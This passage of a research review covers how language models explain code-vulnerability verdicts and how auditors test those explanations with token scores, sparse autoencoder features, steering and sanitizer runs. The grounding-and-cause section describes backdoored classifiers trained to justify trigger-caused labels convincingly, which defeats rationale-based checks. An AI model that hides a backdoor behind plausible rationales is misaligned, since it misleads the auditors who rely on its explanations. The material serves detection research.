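Johnson and colleagues didn't check whether the rationales changed with the names. Separately, they had GPT-4o explain alerts from Semgrep, a static analysis tool. Four security trainers rated the explanations, and all their ratings for "faithful" were good or very good. The study used "faithful" to mean free of invented information, not true to the cause of the verdict. GPT-4o couldn't have reported its own reasons for these alerts, because a Semgrep rule had raised them.

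In one study, GPT-4o's explanations of Semgrep alerts implied a vulnerability even when the alert was false. The prompt had asked the model to explain a "detected vulnerability". The study suggests telling the model to validate each alert first.

### Grounding, support and cause

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, study how much one can learn from a rationale without access to the model's internals. Their classifiers label ordinary text such as film reviews and news stories, not code, and return a short rationale or a quotation with each label. To know what caused a label, they trained models to give a fixed one whenever a hidden phrase appeared, and trained some of these models to justify it convincingly.

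They separate three questions:

- **Grounding:** Does the rationale refer to things that are in the input?
- **Support:** Does the quoted text lead to the same label?
- **Cause:** Did that text lead to this decision?

For grounding, they calculate

$$D = 1 - \max(G_{\text{words}}, G_{\text{clause}}),$$

where G_words is the share of the rationale's content words that also appear in the input, and G_clause is its similarity to the closest clause. If eight out of ten content words appear in the input, D is at most 0.2. For support, they rerun the classifier on the quotation alone and on the input without it.

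The grounding score separated verdicts caused by the hidden phrase from ordinary ones with an AUC of at least 0.94 in 39 of 40 settings. For models trained to give convincing justifications, the AUC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, around the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding the support test raised the AUC to between 0.63 and 0.67. Liu and Zou conclude that the signal is strong for grounding and partial for support, and that establishing the cause is still an open problem.

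Grounding is probably an even weaker test for code, since almost any rationale about a function mentions its variables. A rationale that quotes `malloc(strlen(input))` is grounded because the line exists. It might also pass the support test if the model flags that line when shown nothing else. The model could still have flagged the whole function because of the function's name.

### Scoring the place where code is missing

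Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, found a partial way to locate missing checks, which a heatmap can't highlight. A language model receives a finished program under two instructions, to review its security or to review its style. Each instruction asks for corrected code. The method then measures how willing the model is to reproduce each existing token c under the two instructions:

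$$d_t = \ln p_{\text{style}}(c_t) - \ln p_{\text{security}}(c_t).$$

In one example, a program passes a user's input to Python's `eval`, which runs it as code. The model gives the token that follows `eval` in the program a probability of 51% in the style review and less than 1% in the security review, where it gives more probability to code that parses the input safely. The first probability is more than 51 times the second, so the token's score is above ln 51 ≈ 3.9.

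For `flawed_strdup`, a security reviewer would expect `+ 1` after `strlen(input)`, so the existing closing bracket would get a high score, marking where the missing code belongs. In insecure programs written by 12 language models, the highest-scoring statement was the vulnerable one 58% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. On a sample, a leading language model that named the line directly was right 70% of the time, compared with 54% for the score. The score also doesn't give the condition that triggers the flaw, and it reflects what the reviewing model would change, not why another detector raised an alarm.

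### Splitting activations into features

A more direct way to study a model's reasons is to examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token as the input passes through its layers. These numbers are hard to interpret individually, since a single one may respond to Python syntax, academic citations and Korean text.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few entries in a long list of features. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, use a version that calculates

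$$a = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector a contains the strength of each feature and is about eight times as long as x. JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a\rVert_0,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second counts the active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

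Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. To test whether the feature affects the output, they steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. The list of features may be incomplete, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) points out, so an explanation based on it can miss something the model used.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on security vulnerabilities. It also activates on pictures of people bypassing security measures, so it seems to represent something broader than a coding mistake. When the researchers set it to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote code that had a buffer overflow and didn't free its memory. This shows that the feature can influence the code the model writes, but not that the model would use it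 to judge a function someone else wrote.

### Features that predict wrong or vulnerable code

Tahimic and Cheng searched Gemma-2-2b, a two-billion-parameter model, for features related to correct code. The model solved 29.9% of a set of short Python tasks. One feature predicted the model's failures with an F1 score of 0.821, which they call reliable, but predicting failure every time would also score about 0.82, and the feature's AUC was only about 0.6. They measured the feature just before the model began to write its answer, so it can't have responded to a mistake in the code, only to signs that the task would go wrong.

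Steering with another feature, which was more often active before correct answers, fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. For 1,000 tasks, this means about 28 programs fixed and 44 broken. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. However, the broken outputs included comments and empty strings, so the model may need this direction to write code at all. Tahimic and Cheng didn't test whether the features respond the same way to rewritten versions of a task or program.

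Other researchers use the features as inputs to a bug detector. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, reached F1 scores of up to 0.89, but on a dataset with 90 bugs and a test set of about 36 functions. On a larger dataset, their best score was 0.67. Half of the functions in that dataset are buggy, so flagging every function would achieve the same score.

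In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder and a vulnerability classifier together. The best Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification) was 0.79 on BigVul, 0.24 on PrimeVul and 0.12 on PreciseBugs, a dataset with 13 programming languages. Shan and colleagues attribute the drop to missing knowledge in the underlying models, but the wrong labels and shortcuts in BigVul are another plausible cause.

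SAGE reached 95% of its peak performance with about 220 features, few enough that a person could in principle inspect them all. Shan and colleagues take such results as evidence that SAGE learned defects instead of syntax. But a short list of features can still consist of shortcuts, and a score of 0.12 across many languages is weak evidence that SAGE learned defects. Rewriting the same function in several ways would test this more directly.

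Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, traced how Gemma-2-2b classified 472 functions from PrimeVul. They report that the model mainly recognises safe coding patterns and flags a function when these are absent. If so, a heatmap for a flagged function would have little to highlight, and an irrelevant check elsewhere in the function could make the model miss a flaw.

Function length is a simpler explanation for part of their evidence. They counted between 25,000 and 220,000 active values per layer for vulnerable functions, and between 5,000 and 15,000 for safe ones. An activation vector in this model has only 2,304 numbers, so they probably summed the counts over all tokens, which would make the totals grow with the length of the function. Bian and colleagues found that vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer.

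### Steering models towards secure code

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared where a model's activations contain information about security with where they affect its output. They used simple classifiers rather than sparse autoencoders, training them on the outputs of individual attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then switched off one head at a time and measured whether the model's preference for secure code changed.

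There was almost no correlation between the heads' rankings by classifier accuracy and by effect. For each of five kinds of flaw, the head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by accuracy among the 256 heads tested. Being able to read "vulnerable" from part of a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses that part when it writes code. Similarly, a feature that predicts a label well isn't necessarily one the model uses.

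Yan and Yao then steered the model at the heads that affected its output, pushing it towards both secure and correct code:

| Kind of flaw | Vulnerable outputs, before and after | Correct outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9%, 30.0% | 72.9%, 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9%, 3.9% | 90.2%, 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0%, 37.2% | 25.5%, 27.5% |
| Skipped certificate check | 5.9%, 7.8% | 41.2%, 60.8% |
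| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7%, 0.0% | 58.8%, 94.1% |

The effects range from dramatic improvement to slight harm. Yan and Yao chose the steering strengths using the test questions, so these figures show the best the method can achieve. They also used labels from CodeQL, a static analysis tool, both to build the steering directions and to test them, so some of the improvement could come from avoiding patterns that CodeQL recognises. The experiments don't test whether the same heads matter when equivalent code looks different.

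Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Many Repairs, One Direction*. They built 48,000 pairs of programs that differ only in one cryptographic choice, such as the outdated hash function SHA-1 or its secure replacement SHA-256. Each pair appears in four forms, which vary whether the value is in a variable or directly in the call, and whether it is created on the spot or returned by a helper function.

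They subtracted the average activations of the insecure program from those of the secure one. The resulting vectors pointed in similar directions across the four forms. Vectors for the same kind of repair in different programming languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for different repairs in one language. Adding one shared direction to each of five models raised the share of secure outputs by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points.

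These results show that the internal difference persists across some changes in code structure. It may still depend on surface text, because the average includes the edited tokens and the change from `SHA1` to `SHA256` is nearly the same text in every form and language. To test this, a researcher could hide the familiar names behind neutral wrappers and measure the vectors again.

### Confirming a finding by running the code

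An auditor doesn't need to know a model's reasons to check whether its claim about the code is true. Coding agents can compile a program, run it and try to make it fail. For `flawed_strdup`, an agent could write this test:

```c
int main(void) {
    char *p = flawed_strdup("abc");
    free(p);
    return 0;
}
```

1. The agent compiles the test with a sanitizer and runs it.
2. `strcpy` tries to write four bytes into a three-byte buffer, so the sanitizer stops the program and reports a write past the end.
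3. The agent adds the missing `+ 1` and runs the same test again. The program now finishes normally.

The crash proves that this version of the function writes outside its buffer for this input. The second run supports the explanation because correcting the stated mistake stopped the crash. Anyone with the code, the input and the build settings can repeat both runs, even if the function is renamed. These records let others trace how the finding was reached, which a heatmap does not. Automatic confirmation could also save an auditor a lot of reading when a tool such as CREED produces several findings for each real flaw.

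The crash doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the flaw. The agent called the function directly, and a test can pass values that the real program never would, as can the callers that Risse and colleagues invented for functions labelled safe. A crash caused by input through the program's normal entry point, such as an XML document for libxml2, is much stronger evidence.

Not every flaw causes a crash. To confirm a missing permission check, a test has to specify who should be refused, and an agent can get that wrong. Security tests like this are also rare in ordinary development. *SPLASH* points out that someone who already knows the vulnerability has to write them. Passing ordinary tests doesn't show that a program is secure. Among programs that passed their functional tests, 24–60% of those by open-weight models failed a security test, as did 6% of those by Claude Opus 5.

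A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is little evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. If an agent reports ten possible flaws and triggers four of them, the other six may be false alarms, or the agent may not have found the right input. Flaws that it never suspected don't appear in either number. Similarly, when a fuzzer finds no crash, the code may have no flaw that causes one, or the fuzzer may not have tried the right input.

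The model's reasons also remain unknown. An agent might test `flawed_strdup` only because of its name and still produce a valid crash, but it might never test the same code under the name `f1`. An auditor could measure this by renaming the identifiers in programs with known flaws and counting how many of those flaws the agent still confirms.
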